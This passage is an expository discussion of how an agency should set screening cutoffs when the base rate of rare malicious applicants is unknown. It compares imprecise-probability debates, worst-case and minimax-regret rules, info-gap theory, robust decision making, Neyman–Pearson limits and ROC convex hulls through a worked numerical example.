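Carr objects that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence is too vague to pick out 10⁻⁷, it is also too vague to show that the range stops at 10⁻⁵ and not at 2 × 10⁻⁵. A defender of ranges could say that several ranges are reasonable, but a precise Bayesian could equally say that several single numbers are. Carr would keep precise probabilities and add uncertainty about which of them the evidence supports. According to Carr, Walley more or less conceded that the ends are arbitrary. Walley usually treated a range as an incomplete description of someone's beliefs,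 which can stop at a convenient place.

A range can also be too wide to learn from. If a set of priors gives estimates covering every probability from 0 to 1, the estimates will still cover that whole range after any ordinary evidence, because for any given value, some prior in the set is strong enough to end up there. Walley accepted this as the natural result of complete ignorance, and said that a slightly narrower range can lead to reasonable conclusions.

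### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that ranges fail as a guide to action. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a person who cares only about money and thinks that the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Somebody offers this person two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

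The person knows that both bets will be offered and will learn nothing about the weather between the two offers. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. The committee is split on each, so the natural rule allows the person to refuse either. But refusing both brings nothing, while accepting both guarantees $5. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, since every probability is below 60% or above 40%.

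Elga then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but keeps the range. One candidate is to bet according to the midpoint, 45%, but then the evidence fixes an exact price for every bet, which the range was supposed to avoid. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, so that a person who refuses Bet A must then think rain likely. Under that rule, someone who decides to wear a raincoat must become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather.

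The person could instead plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, or judge whole sequences of choices as rational or irrational. Elga objects that by the time Bet B arrives, accepting it has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

A screening agency could make the same mistake. Suppose that half of the $10 per applicant for following up flags keeps investigators on staff, and the other half pays for their work on the flags. In January the agency keeps the investigators because π might be as high as 10⁻⁵. In March it decides not to follow up flags because π might be as low as 10⁻⁹. The range allows both decisions, but together they cost $5 per applicant and achieve nothing. Dismissing the investigators in January would have been better at every value of π.

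Elga later weakened the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), accepting that a person escapes it by thinking ahead and choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. This person sees that if they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B and gain a certain $5, whereas if they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B and get nothing. So they accept both. But people who follow this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

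Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how choices in a sequence must fit together. They think a rational person may refuse both bets, and that Elga's reasoning would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers another rule that gives the right answer for the two bets, then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for defenders of ranges to solve. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still uses Elga's original argument to set aside the claim that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

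The agency could avoid wasting money by making both decisions at one meeting. That would solve its practical problem, but it would not settle the dispute over whether a rational person could have made the two decisions separately.

### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White published a different objection in 2010. It concerns a claim, X, about which you know nothing, so your range for X is 0 to 1. Somebody who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes whichever is true of "X" and "not X" on the heads side, writes the other on the tails side, and paints over the markings that show which side is heads. The argument then runs as follows:

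1. Before the toss, the chance of heads is exactly 50%, because the coin is fair.
2. The coin lands with "X" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false.
3. Your range for heads must now match your range for X, which is 0 to 1.
4. If the coin had landed with "not X" facing up, your range for heads would also have become 0 to 1.
5. So you knew before the toss that you would lose your exact opinion about heads, whatever you saw. If you could foresee that, you should not have held the exact opinion in the first place.

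Dilation is the widening of a probability range after new evidence. White thinks this widening is absurd for a fair coin, and blames the use of a range.

Joyce and others reply that each committee member reasons correctly. A member who thinks X is 90% likely will put heads at 90% on seeing "X" and at 10% on seeing "not X", which averages 50%, as it should. The range is the same in both cases, but the members who give high probabilities in one case give low probabilities in the other. People with different precise opinions about X would also agree about the coin at first and disagree after seeing it, without any of them making a mistake.

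Something similar could happen in counter-intelligence. Suppose a leak is equally likely to have come from either of two offices, and an informant names the first. An honest informant would name the right office and a double agent the wrong one, but the agency has no idea which this informant is. An official who gives even odds that the informant is honest can ignore the report, but one whose probability for the informant's honesty ranges from 0 to 1 now has the same range for the first office's guilt.

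If finding the leak in the first office is worth $100,000 and a search costs $40,000, every committee member expects, before the report, to gain $10,000 by searching that office. After the report, whichever office the informant names, some member expects the search to lose $40,000. An official who judges by the worst case will call off the search, and would have paid up to $10,000 not to hear the report. The reply to White explains why the range widens, but such an official may still be better off without the report.

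### An applicant who scores 3.2

The dispute affects what an official does with an applicant who scores 3.2, which has a likelihood ratio of 164. An official who uses the mean of the log-uniform distribution estimates the probability of malice at about one in 5,600. That is well above the action threshold of one in 100,000, so the official investigates. This official doesn't need a special rule for uncertainty, but should be able to defend the distribution and should revise it after each confirmed case.

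Elga argues that a rational person must have a precise probability, but allows that two rational people may have different ones on the same evidence. An official whose mean is 10⁻⁸ would put the probability at one in 610,000 and let the applicant in. If officials at different agencies disagree about this, a defence of precise probabilities does not help settle the disagreement.

An official who keeps the whole range gets a probability between one in 6 million and one in 610. The threshold falls inside that range, so the evidence alone doesn't determine whether to investigate. The official needs another rule, and should apply it to related decisions together to avoid paying for investigators who do nothing. As before, only scores between 1.5 and 4.57 are in dispute.

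Both officials' decisions depend heavily on the top of the range. If it rises to 10⁻⁴, the official who uses the mean lowers the cutoff from 2.24 to 1.55. For the official who keeps the range, the lowest score in dispute falls from 1.5 to 0.73, and the share of innocent applicants whose cases the evidence cannot settle rises from 7% to 23%.

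## Choosing an action when only a range of base rates is known

An official who keeps the whole range of base rates, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, still has to pick one cutoff for the applicants' scores. In *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2018) splits such a choice into two steps. The first is to drop any option if another does at least as well whatever the truth is. In the worked example, where it costs $1,000 to investigate an innocent applicant and $100 million to miss a malicious one, this step rules out all cutoffs below 1.50 and above 4.57. For instance, a cutoff of 1.0 costs more than a cutoff of 1.50 at every base rate in the range.

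The second step is to choose among the remaining cutoffs. Manski, an economist who writes about medical care, thinks there are several reasonable ways to do this but no best one.

### The worst case

The most cautious method is to plan for the worst base rate in the range. The official finds the highest expected loss each cutoff could have across the range, then chooses the cutoff for which that loss is lowest. Brown and Cox recommended the same approach for the attacker with two plans. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in 1989 by proving that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms, somewhat weaker than Savage's, acts as if following it.

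The rule accounts for the choices most people make with Ellsberg's urn. The urn might hold no black balls, so the worst case for a bet on black is certain loss, while a bet on red wins 30 times in 90. The urn might also hold no yellow balls, in which case a bet on red or yellow wins only 30 times in 90, while a bet on black or yellow wins 60 times in 90 whatever the mix. A person who judges each bet by its worst case therefore prefers red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

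In screening, a higher π means more missed attackers and practically the same number of innocent applicants, so for any cutoff worth considering, the loss is highest at the top of the range. The rule therefore gives a cutoff of 1.50, the same as if π were known to be 10⁻⁵, and the expected loss is at most $134 per applicant.

The rest of the range does not affect that answer. If π is really 10⁻⁹, the agency spends $67 million on a million applicants when there is only about one chance in a thousand that any of them is malicious. Manski reports that Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic".

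### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative, published in 1951, uses regret, which is the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the action that would have been best had π been known. The official finds the maximum regret possible for each cutoff and chooses the cutoff with the smallest maximum.

| Cutoff | Regret per applicant if π is 10⁻⁹ | Regret per applicant if π is 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
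| 4.57 | $0 | $808 |
| 2.24 | $12 | $103 |
| 1.89 | $29 | $29 |
| 1.50 | $67 | $0 |

To find a cutoff's greatest regret, the official needs to check only the two ends of the range. Regret is the cutoff's expected loss, a straight line in π, minus the lowest achievable loss, which is the curve in Varshney and Varshney's proof. For a cutoff of 1.89, regret is zero at a π of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ and grows in both directions from there, so it is greatest at one end of the range.

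Raising the cutoff lowers the regret at the lowest base rate in the range and increases it at the highest. The maximum regret is smallest at a cutoff of 1.89, where the two are equal. This cutoff catches 87% of malicious applicants and flags 29,400 innocent ones per million. It costs at most $29 more per applicant than the best cutoff for the true base rate.

The lower limit of the range hardly matters. Lowering it from 10⁻⁹ to zero changes the regret by about ten cents, and raising it a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁷, moves the cutoff only to 1.87. The argument over nuclear terrorism was mostly about the lower limit, and an agency using minimax regret with these stakes could leave such an argument unresolved.

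Manski shows that, for a yes/no decision about one patient, minimax regret amounts to acting as if the probability of illness were at the middle of its range. Suppose a doctor knows only that the risk is between 20% and 40%, and treatment is worthwhile above 35%. Planning for the worst case means using 40% and treating the patient, while minimax regret means using 30% and not treating.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, apply minimax regret to computer predictions of risk that may be somewhat wrong. They imagine a treatment that is worthwhile above a 5% risk and a patient whose predicted risk is 4%. If the prediction could be off by two points in either direction, the middle of the range is still 4%, and the doctor should not treat. If it could be off by seven points, the true risk lies between 0 and 11%, because it cannot be negative, so the middle is 5.5%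 and the doctor should treat. They find that the threshold should drop in this way only when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. They tested the idea on data about brain injuries and found realistic cases in which the lower threshold led to better decisions.

Manski also considers a planner who treats many patients and can split them between two treatments. Under minimax regret, such a planner always splits them, which limits the damage if one treatment is bad and also provides an experiment. For the yes/no test with a Λ of 90, the agency would follow up a random 99% of flags. Following up all of them risks a regret of $9.91 per applicant, and following up 99% lowers this only to $9.80.

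One reason people have doubted minimax regret is that its answer depends on whether the official sets a policy or decides case by case. Suppose the official waits to see each score. Investigating a person whose score has a likelihood ratio of Λ wastes at most $1,000, which happens if π is at the bottom of the range. Letting the person in costs at most Λ × $1,000 − $1,000, which happens if π is at the top. These are equal when Λ is 2, a score of 1.73, so an applicant who scores 1.8 is investigated under the case-by-case method but not under the policy. The policy investigates fewer people because its regret at 10⁻⁹ includes the cost of investigating every innocent person it flags, even those with very high scores. Since π is the same for all applicants, it makes more sense to set one policy for all of them.

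Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the choice. If the only available cutoffs were 1.73 and 1.89, their greatest regrets would be $12 and $19, and the official would choose 1.73. Now add the option of not screening at all. Its regret could be as high as about $856 per applicant, but it would be the cheapest option if π were 10⁻⁹. The greatest regret for 1.73 therefore rises to $42, while the one for 1.89 rises only to $29, and the official switches to 1.89. A defender of the rule can answer that regret is meant to measure what the agency gave up, and that the agency gives up more when there was a cheaper alternative. That answer will not satisfy people who think a preference between two cutoffs should depend only on those two cutoffs.

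### How wrong the estimate can be

Both rules need a range with definite ends. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for people who have an estimate but do not know how far off it might be. They set a limit on the loss they can accept, then choose the action for which the estimate can be most wrong before the loss passes that limit. The largest error an action can tolerate is called its robustness. Ben-Haim (2012) defends the approach in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, arguing that learning from experience always relies on untestable assumptions. Models are still worth using, but people should expect them to err.

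Suppose the agency's best guess for π is 10⁻⁷, the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. This table gives the highest base rate at which each cutoff keeps the expected cost within a limit.

| Limit per applicant | Cutoff 3.04 | Cutoff 2.24 | Cutoff 1.89 | Cutoff 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | none | none |
| $50 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | none |
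| $100 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the limit is $50, a cutoff of 3.04 keeps costs within it for base rates up to 9.5 times the guess, a cutoff of 2.24 up to 17 times, and a cutoff of 1.89 up to 15 times. A cutoff of 1.50 exceeds the limit at any base rate, because investigating innocent applicants alone costs $67. The cutoff of 3.04 would be best if the guess were exactly right, but at this limit it is less robust than 2.24 or 1.89. With a limit of $15 it is the most robust of the four, and with a limit of $100 it is the least.

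In *Inspections to Avert Terrorism*, Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005) consider a port that inspects a sample of similar shipping containers, one of which may hide a terrorist's weapon. Nobody knows how likely that is. Inspecting more containers always lowers the risk of a successful attack, but inspections cost money, and they found that a port can become less certain of achieving a minimum overall result as it inspects more. The agency in the worked example has the same difficulty. With a limit of $50, lowering the cutoff makes the agency more robust until the cutoff reaches about 2.08. Below that it becomes less robust, and at about 1.64 the false alarms use up the whole $50.

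The cutoff of 2.08 is also the worst-case answer for a range that stops at 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the limit were $134, the most robust cutoff would be 1.50, the worst-case answer for the agency's actual range. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three methods on the problem of inspecting imported animals, also connects info-gap theory with the worst-case rule. In screening, the two methods differ mainly in what the official must supply, which is the highest believable base rate for the worst-case rule and the largest bearable loss for info-gap theory. An official who knows the budget much better than the number of spies may reasonably prefer info-gap theory.

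Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, use the same idea to define security. A country is more secure, on their definition, if an attack could be more probable without the expected loss passing an acceptable limit. They assume that an attacker can choose among N identical ways in, that the country defends n of them, and that an attack on a defended one always fails. The highest tolerable probability of an attack is then

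(acceptable loss / loss from a successful attack) × N/(N − n)

For example, suppose a country has 1,000 ways in, an attack would cost it $10 billion, and it accepts an expected loss of $50 million. With no defences, it can tolerate a 0.5% chance of an attack. Defending 500 of the ways in doubles the tolerable chance to 1%, and defending 950 raises it to 10%. Each extra defence raises the tolerable chance by more than the one before, and Stranlund and Field conclude that as a security budget grows, the country should spend more on stopping attacks and less on limiting the damage.

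This result holds only if the attacker cannot tell which entry points the country defends. An attacker who can see the guards will use one of the other 50, and the tolerable chance falls back to 0.5%. The formula protects the country from error about how often terrorists attack, but it relies on an assumption about how they choose a target.

### Medical tests with an uncertain base rate

Ben-Haim and Dacso apply info-gap theory to the positive predictive value, the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. In their example, the test is right about 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and an estimated 15% of people are ill, with an error of five points or more. These estimates give a predictive value of 61%. If the doctor can accept an error of 20 points in the predictive value, the true share of sick people can be up to 7.5 points above or below the estimate. Ben-Haim and Dacso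 consider this margin too small, because the five-point error was only a rough guess.

They then show that a less accurate estimate can be more reliable. If exactly 15% of people are sick, the correct predictive value is 61%, and a doctor who puts it at 46% is wrong. But if the doctor can accept an error of more than 29 points, the estimate of 46% stays within that error over a wider range of base rates than 61% does. This is because the predictive value falls quickly when the disease is rarer than expected and rises slowly when it is more common, so a lower estimate leaves more room for the larger fall.

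They also find that when the disease is rare, a test with more false positives has a more robust predictive value, and they suggest that this might justify using tests that are less specific than they could be. But when a test for a rare disease flags many healthy people, its predictive value is robust because it is close to zero whatever the exact base rate. Giving up specificity therefore makes the predictive value easier to estimate but the test less useful.

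For rare malicious events, it matters even more which quantity the agency limits. In the worked example, the yes/no test has a predictive value between about 9 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁴, depending on π. An official who estimated it at zero would be wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the action threshold of one in 100,000 lies within that range, so even an error that small could change the decision whether to investigate. The agency should limit the money or lives it could lose, as Moffitt and colleagues did, and not the error in a probability.

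### Trying a plan in many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, the RAND researchers who described deep uncertainty, developed robust decision making for problems with many uncertain quantities. Planners start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. A computer tests the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and the planners look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again. They can wait until the end to consider likelihood, and then they need to judge only whether the remaining failures are likely enough to justify a different plan.

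Lempert and other RAND researchers used such methods to study terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared three policies: keeping the act, having no government programme, and extending the act to nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks with no other changes. According to RAND's *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance*, the existing programme performed well on several measures for conventional attacks. *Evaluating Alternatives for Renewing TRIA in an Uncertain World* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) concluded that it did not deal effectively with unconventional attacks. The researchers found this weakness without having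 to agree on the probability of an attack, and they proposed specific reforms to address it.

A small version for the worked example can use 30 futures, one for every combination of five values of π from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, three costs of a missed attacker ($10 million, $100 million and $1 billion), and two gaps between the average innocent and malicious scores (2 and 3 points). The plan is the cutoff of 2.24, which someone who averages over the range would choose, and it fails in any future where its regret exceeds $50 per applicant.

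The plan fails in six of the 30 futures, with a regret of between $103 and more than $5,000. In the other 24, the regret never exceeds $13. The six failures are exactly the futures in which π times the cost of an attack is at least $1,000, the price of investigating one person. The quality of the test affects how bad a failure is, but not which futures the plan fails in. The agency therefore has to find out whether π times the cost of an attack might be as high as $1,000. It doesn't need to settle the two values separately, and it can postpone the argument about how accurate the test is.

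The planners could revise the plan so that the agency starts with a cutoff of 2.24 and lowers it to 1.50 after catching its first malicious applicant. If π is 10⁻⁵ and an attack costs $100 million, the first catch comes after about 129,000 applicants on average, and the revision reduces the avoidable loss over the first million applicants from $103 million to about $13 million. If π is 10⁻⁹, a catch is so unlikely that the revision costs almost nothing.

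But the revised plan still fails if attackers are ten times rarer and do ten times as much harm. Catching the first attacker then takes about 1.3 million applicants on average, and the avoidable loss over the first million is still about $71 per applicant. The planners would need a different approach for that case, such as a lower starting cutoff.

The exercise describes the futures in which the plan fails, and that description stays correct when planners disagree about how likely those futures are. The result "six in 30" is not a probability of failure, because it depends on which futures the planners included and on the $50 limit they chose. If they had added futures in which an attack costs $10 billion, for example, the plan would have failed more often.

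### The top of the range

The worst-case rule and minimax regret don't require a probability distribution over π, but they depend heavily on the highest value of π the official is willing to consider. The next table keeps the bottom of the range at 10⁻⁹ and varies the top. For comparison, the last column gives the answer from averaging over the log-uniform distribution.

| Top of the range | Worst case: cutoff (innocent applicants flagged) | Minimax regret | Log-uniform average |
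|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.27 (1.2%) | 2.61 (0.5%) | 2.91 (0.2%) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 (6.7%) | 1.89 (2.9%) | 2.24 (1.3%) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 (23%) | 1.19 (12%) | 1.55 (6%) |

An agency that uses the worst-case rule and decides that a base rate of 10⁻⁴ is possible will investigate 23% of innocent applicants. It may include that rate without any evidence for it, because an official cannot rule it out. Officials who expect blame for any attack they miss have a motive to keep very high rates in the range, and under this rule one such official can set the policy.

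A supporter of the rules can reply that all three columns change, so averaging does not avoid the problem either. The supporter can add that a record with no malicious cases helps to set the top of the range, though not the bottom. An audit of 300,000 random applicants that finds nobody malicious can put the top at about 10⁻⁵, but no such audit, however large, can show that π is at least 10⁻⁹. This is a good reply for an agency that has done a reliable audit. An agency that hasn't is guessing at the top of the range, and the worst-case rule bases its policy on that guess.

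Ben-Haim and Dacso stress that info-gap theory does not assume a known worst case, because the set of possible errors can keep growing around the estimate. But the official has to choose a limit on the loss instead. In the worked example, raising that limit from $15 to $100 lowers the most robust cutoff in the table from 3.04 to 1.89.

### The estimate at the centre

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher and longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that the theory measures robustness only near the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is probably poor, so an action may be very safe near it and still fail at the true value. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, adds that the theory's measure is a reinvention of the radius of stability, which dates from about 1960 and is itself a simple case of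 a worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed around 1940.

The first objection does not affect the table with the three limits. In that table, the expected cost always rises with π, so each cutoff fails only above a certain base rate. An official who began from 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁷ would rank the cutoffs in the same order.

The estimated base rate matters when the agency limits its regret instead of its total cost, because regret can exceed the limit when the true rate is either too low or too high for the cutoff. Suppose the limit is $20 per applicant. If the estimate is 10⁻⁷, the cutoff of 3.04 stays within the limit at every lower rate and at rates up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, 11 times the estimate, while the cutoff of 1.89 already exceeds the limit at the estimate, with a regret of $24. If the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the cutoff of 3.04 exceeds the limit once the true rate is about 8%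 higher than the estimate, while 1.89 stays within the limit from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. Which cutoff appears robust therefore depends on the estimate, which nobody trusts.

Moffitt and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their study of containers. As Sniedovich explains, they measured robustness by counting all the possible outcomes in which a plan meets the requirement, however far those outcomes are from an estimate. Moffitt and colleagues described their method as a generalisation of info-gap theory, but Sniedovich argues that it is a worst-case rule and has nothing to do with the theory. A more important problem is that the analyst needs a list of outcomes, and counting each one equally comes close to giving them equal probabilities. If the range of π were divided into equal steps, the count would favour low cutoffs, because nine tenths of the steps lie above 10⁻⁶. Dividing the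 range into powers of ten would give the low rates much more influence.

Ben-Haim's supporters can fairly say that every method needs a starting point. The starting estimate in an info-gap analysis is explicit, and anyone can repeat the analysis with a different one. The agency should repeat it this way and distrust a cutoff that is robust from only one starting estimate.

### Caution about innocent people

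All these rules are cautious about π, which at these stakes means guarding against attacks. Lowering the cutoff from 2.24 to the worst-case answer of 1.50 is certain to make the agency investigate about 54,000 more innocent people in every million, while the attacks this guards against may not happen.

The rules can also be cautious about innocent people if the official treats their losses as uncertain too. The worked example sets the cost of investigating an innocent applicant at exactly $1,000, but the CIA officers who spent years in limbo after unresolved polygraph tests lost far more. If the cost could be anywhere from $1,000 to $10,000, the worst case is a cost of $10,000 and a π of 10⁻⁵. The best cutoff is then 2.27 instead of 1.50, and the agency would flag 11,700 innocent applicants per million instead of 66,800. The same rule therefore gives very different policies depending on which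 quantities the official treats as uncertain, and allowing for uncertainty about attackers but not about innocent people's losses favors catching attackers over protecting the innocent.

Someone who thinks it wrong to investigate people without good grounds may object even to this version, because it still gives the harm a weight and adds it to the rest. A higher weight makes the agency more reluctant to investigate innocent people, but whatever the weight, it may investigate any number of them if the feared attack is bad enough.

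### The base rate implied by a rule

The statistician Gelman (2009) printed a reader's letter that raises a more general doubt. It quotes a theorem of Wald's that any decision rule that no other rule dominates is best for some prior distribution. In the worked example, each cutoff between 1.50 and 4.57 is best for a single value of π. The worst-case cutoff is best for a π of 10⁻⁵, the minimax-regret cutoff for 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the info-gap cutoff with a $50 limit for 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, while the log-uniform average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A critic can conclude that the official has chosen a base rate after all and might as well choose it openly.

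But the implied base rate depends on how much damage spies can do, and a belief about how common they are should not. If a successful attack cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, minimax regret would give a cutoff of 1.19, which implies a π of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. The base rate is a by-product of choosing a cutoff for a stated reason. Calculating it is still worthwhile, because an official who finds that a rule implies 10⁻⁵, and thinks that absurd, has learned that the range is too wide.

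The highest implied rate is only about nine times the lowest, although the range spans a factor of 10,000. If officials agree on the range but not on the rule, they can disagree only about applicants who score between 1.50 and 2.24, who make up about 5% of the innocent applicants and 16% of the malicious ones. Before they adopted any rule, the disputed scores included 87% of the malicious applicants. All four rules would have the agency investigate the applicant who scored 3.2. An applicant who scored 2.0 would be investigated under the worst-case rule and minimax regret, but not under the other two.

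## Screening and inspection rules that rely less on the base rate

The worst-case rule, minimax regret and info-gap theory all need a range of base rates or an estimate of π. Other rules start from something an agency can choose or measure, such as the number of innocent people it is willing to stop or the number of investigators it employs. The agency usually still needs the base rate later to decide how large that number should be.

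### A fixed false positive rate

In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would seldom be wrong in the long run, because they doubted that a test could show whether any single hypothesis was true. Their example is a rule that rejects true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times. If the hypothesis is that an applicant is innocent, this means a false positive rate of at most 1%.

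In the worked example, 1% of innocent applicants score above 2.33, so the agency investigates everyone above that cutoff and catches 75% of the malicious ones. No other rule with the same false positive rate catches more. For each innocent person a rule flags below the cutoff, it must leave one above the cutoff unflagged. The likelihood ratio Λ is 11.9 at 2.33 and rises with the score, so this exchange loses more malicious applicants than it gains.

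The agency can set this cutoff without knowing π, and it can check the false positive rate with data it already has. If it screens 10,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, it can measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. To fix the sensitivity instead, it would need a sample of known spies. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, warns that a rule fitted to a sample tends to exceed its limit on new cases, so the agency should aim a little below 1%.

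*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) points out that such limits still hold when the proportions of the two classes change, provided that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. A limit on the share of flagged people who are innocent is not guaranteed to hold, because that share depends on π. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) proves a similar result for data after someone has added or removed cases of one class. This changes the cutoff that minimises the overall error rate, but not the cutoff for a fixed false positive rate. The result matters to an agency whose files omit the spies it never caught.

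Whether 1% is the best false positive rate still depends on the base rate π, because each rate in the table gives a cutoff that is best for only one value of π.

| False positive rate | Cutoff x | Malicious applicants caught | π at which this cutoff is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

An official who tightens the limit on false alarms from 1% to 0.1% is acting as if attackers were ten times rarer, or as if an attack did a tenth of the harm. Neyman and Pearson left the choice of limit to the investigator. They compared it to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on the danger from released criminals.

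A fixed rate can also be defended even when π is known. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, notes that a threshold based on costs should change with the share of suspects who are guilty. It also reports the legal scholar E. K. Cheng's view that courts should convict as many guilty people as they can while keeping the chance of a false conviction acceptably low. On that view, an innocent applicant should face the same 1% chance of an investigation whether officials believe spies are common or rare.

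But the agency cannot tell from the limit whether it should screen anyone. Investigating 1% of innocent applicants costs $10 per applicant screened. Screening averts an expected loss of $750 per applicant if π is 10⁻⁵, but only 7.5 cents if π is 10⁻⁹. The programme breaks even when π is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

### A fixed number of investigations

An agency with a fixed staff may be unable to choose its false positive rate. If it can investigate 2,000 applicants in every million, it should rank everyone by the probability of malice and start at the top. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's prior odds by their likelihood ratio Λ, so if everyone has the same base rate π, changing π multiplies all the posterior odds by the same factor and does not change the ranking. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which is about choosing which of a language model's answers to send for review, makes the general point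 that with a fixed number of reviews, only the order of the scores matters, and they need not be accurate probabilities.

Since nearly all applicants are innocent, investigating 2,000 per million means a false positive rate of about 0.2%. The cutoff is then 2.88, and the agency catches 55% of malicious applicants.

The order does change if groups have different base rates. Suppose applicants for permanent jobs are ten times as likely as visitors to be malicious, because lasting access is more useful to a spy. A visitor scores 3.0, with a Λ of 90, and an applicant scores 2.5, with a Λ of 20. If π is 10⁻⁷ for visitors and 10⁻⁶ for applicants, the visitor's probability of malice is one in 111,000 and the applicant's is one in 50,000, so the applicant should come first despite the lower score. The order would be the same if both base rates were a thousand times lower.

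The agency therefore needs only the ratio between the groups' base rates. In this case the order reverses when the ratio falls below 4.5. But with few known spies in either group, the ratio may be no easier to estimate than π.

Risk-based screening is easier where the offence is common. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* finds that police officers searching for weapons responded only slightly to risk, frisking even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. They could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by frisking only people with a high probability of carrying one.

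Ranking also assumes that all cases are present at once, but real cases arrive over time. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed records of computer intrusions through a system that could raise at most ten alerts in a given period. In one data set, earlier alerts had filled the queue, so the system discarded both pieces of a labelled attack even though four of its five detectors had agreed on them. In another data set, both attacks reached the analysts under the same limit.

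*PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, compared flagging a fixed share of recent payments with flagging payments above a probability cutoff. With a good scoring system, the fixed share did worse on average in every scenario, and the gap was widest when the simulated bank had half the usual analysts. A fixed share produces as many alerts in an hour without fraud as in an hour with it, and more of its alerts expired before an analyst could review them. The fixed share did better only when the scores became so extreme that the probability cutoff stopped working.

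The agency still needs the base rate π to decide how many investigators to employ. The last person investigated has a Λ of about 62, so that investigation is worth its $1,000 only if π is above 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If π is 10⁻⁵, the agency should do about 33 times as many investigations, and if π is 10⁻⁹, it should do only two or three per million applicants.

### Comparing tests before choosing π

Some tests are not worth buying at any base rate. Suppose the agency can choose among the yes/no test from earlier and two others:

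| Test | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.01% | 40% |
| Middling | 0.5% | 55% |
| Yes/no | 1% | 90% |

The agency could give the strict test to a random half of the applicants and the yes/no test to the rest. It would then flag about 0.5% of innocent applicants and catch 65% of malicious ones, which beats the middling test. So the middling test is never the best choice, whatever π and the costs are.

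Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, turned this reasoning into a general method. They plot each test as a point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical. They add a point at the bottom left for flagging nobody and one at the top right for flagging everybody, then stretch a line over the outermost points like a rubber band. A test can be best under some conditions only if it touches this line, called the ROC convex hull. The middling test lies below the line, so it is never the best choice.

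Two tests have the same expected cost when the slope of the line between them equals

C × (1 − π)/(B × π)

The slope between the strict test and the yes/no test is about 50, so with the agency's costs the two tests are equally good at a base rate π of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The agency should flag nobody if π is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, use the strict test from there up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, use the yes/no test up to about 10⁻⁴, and investigate everyone above that.

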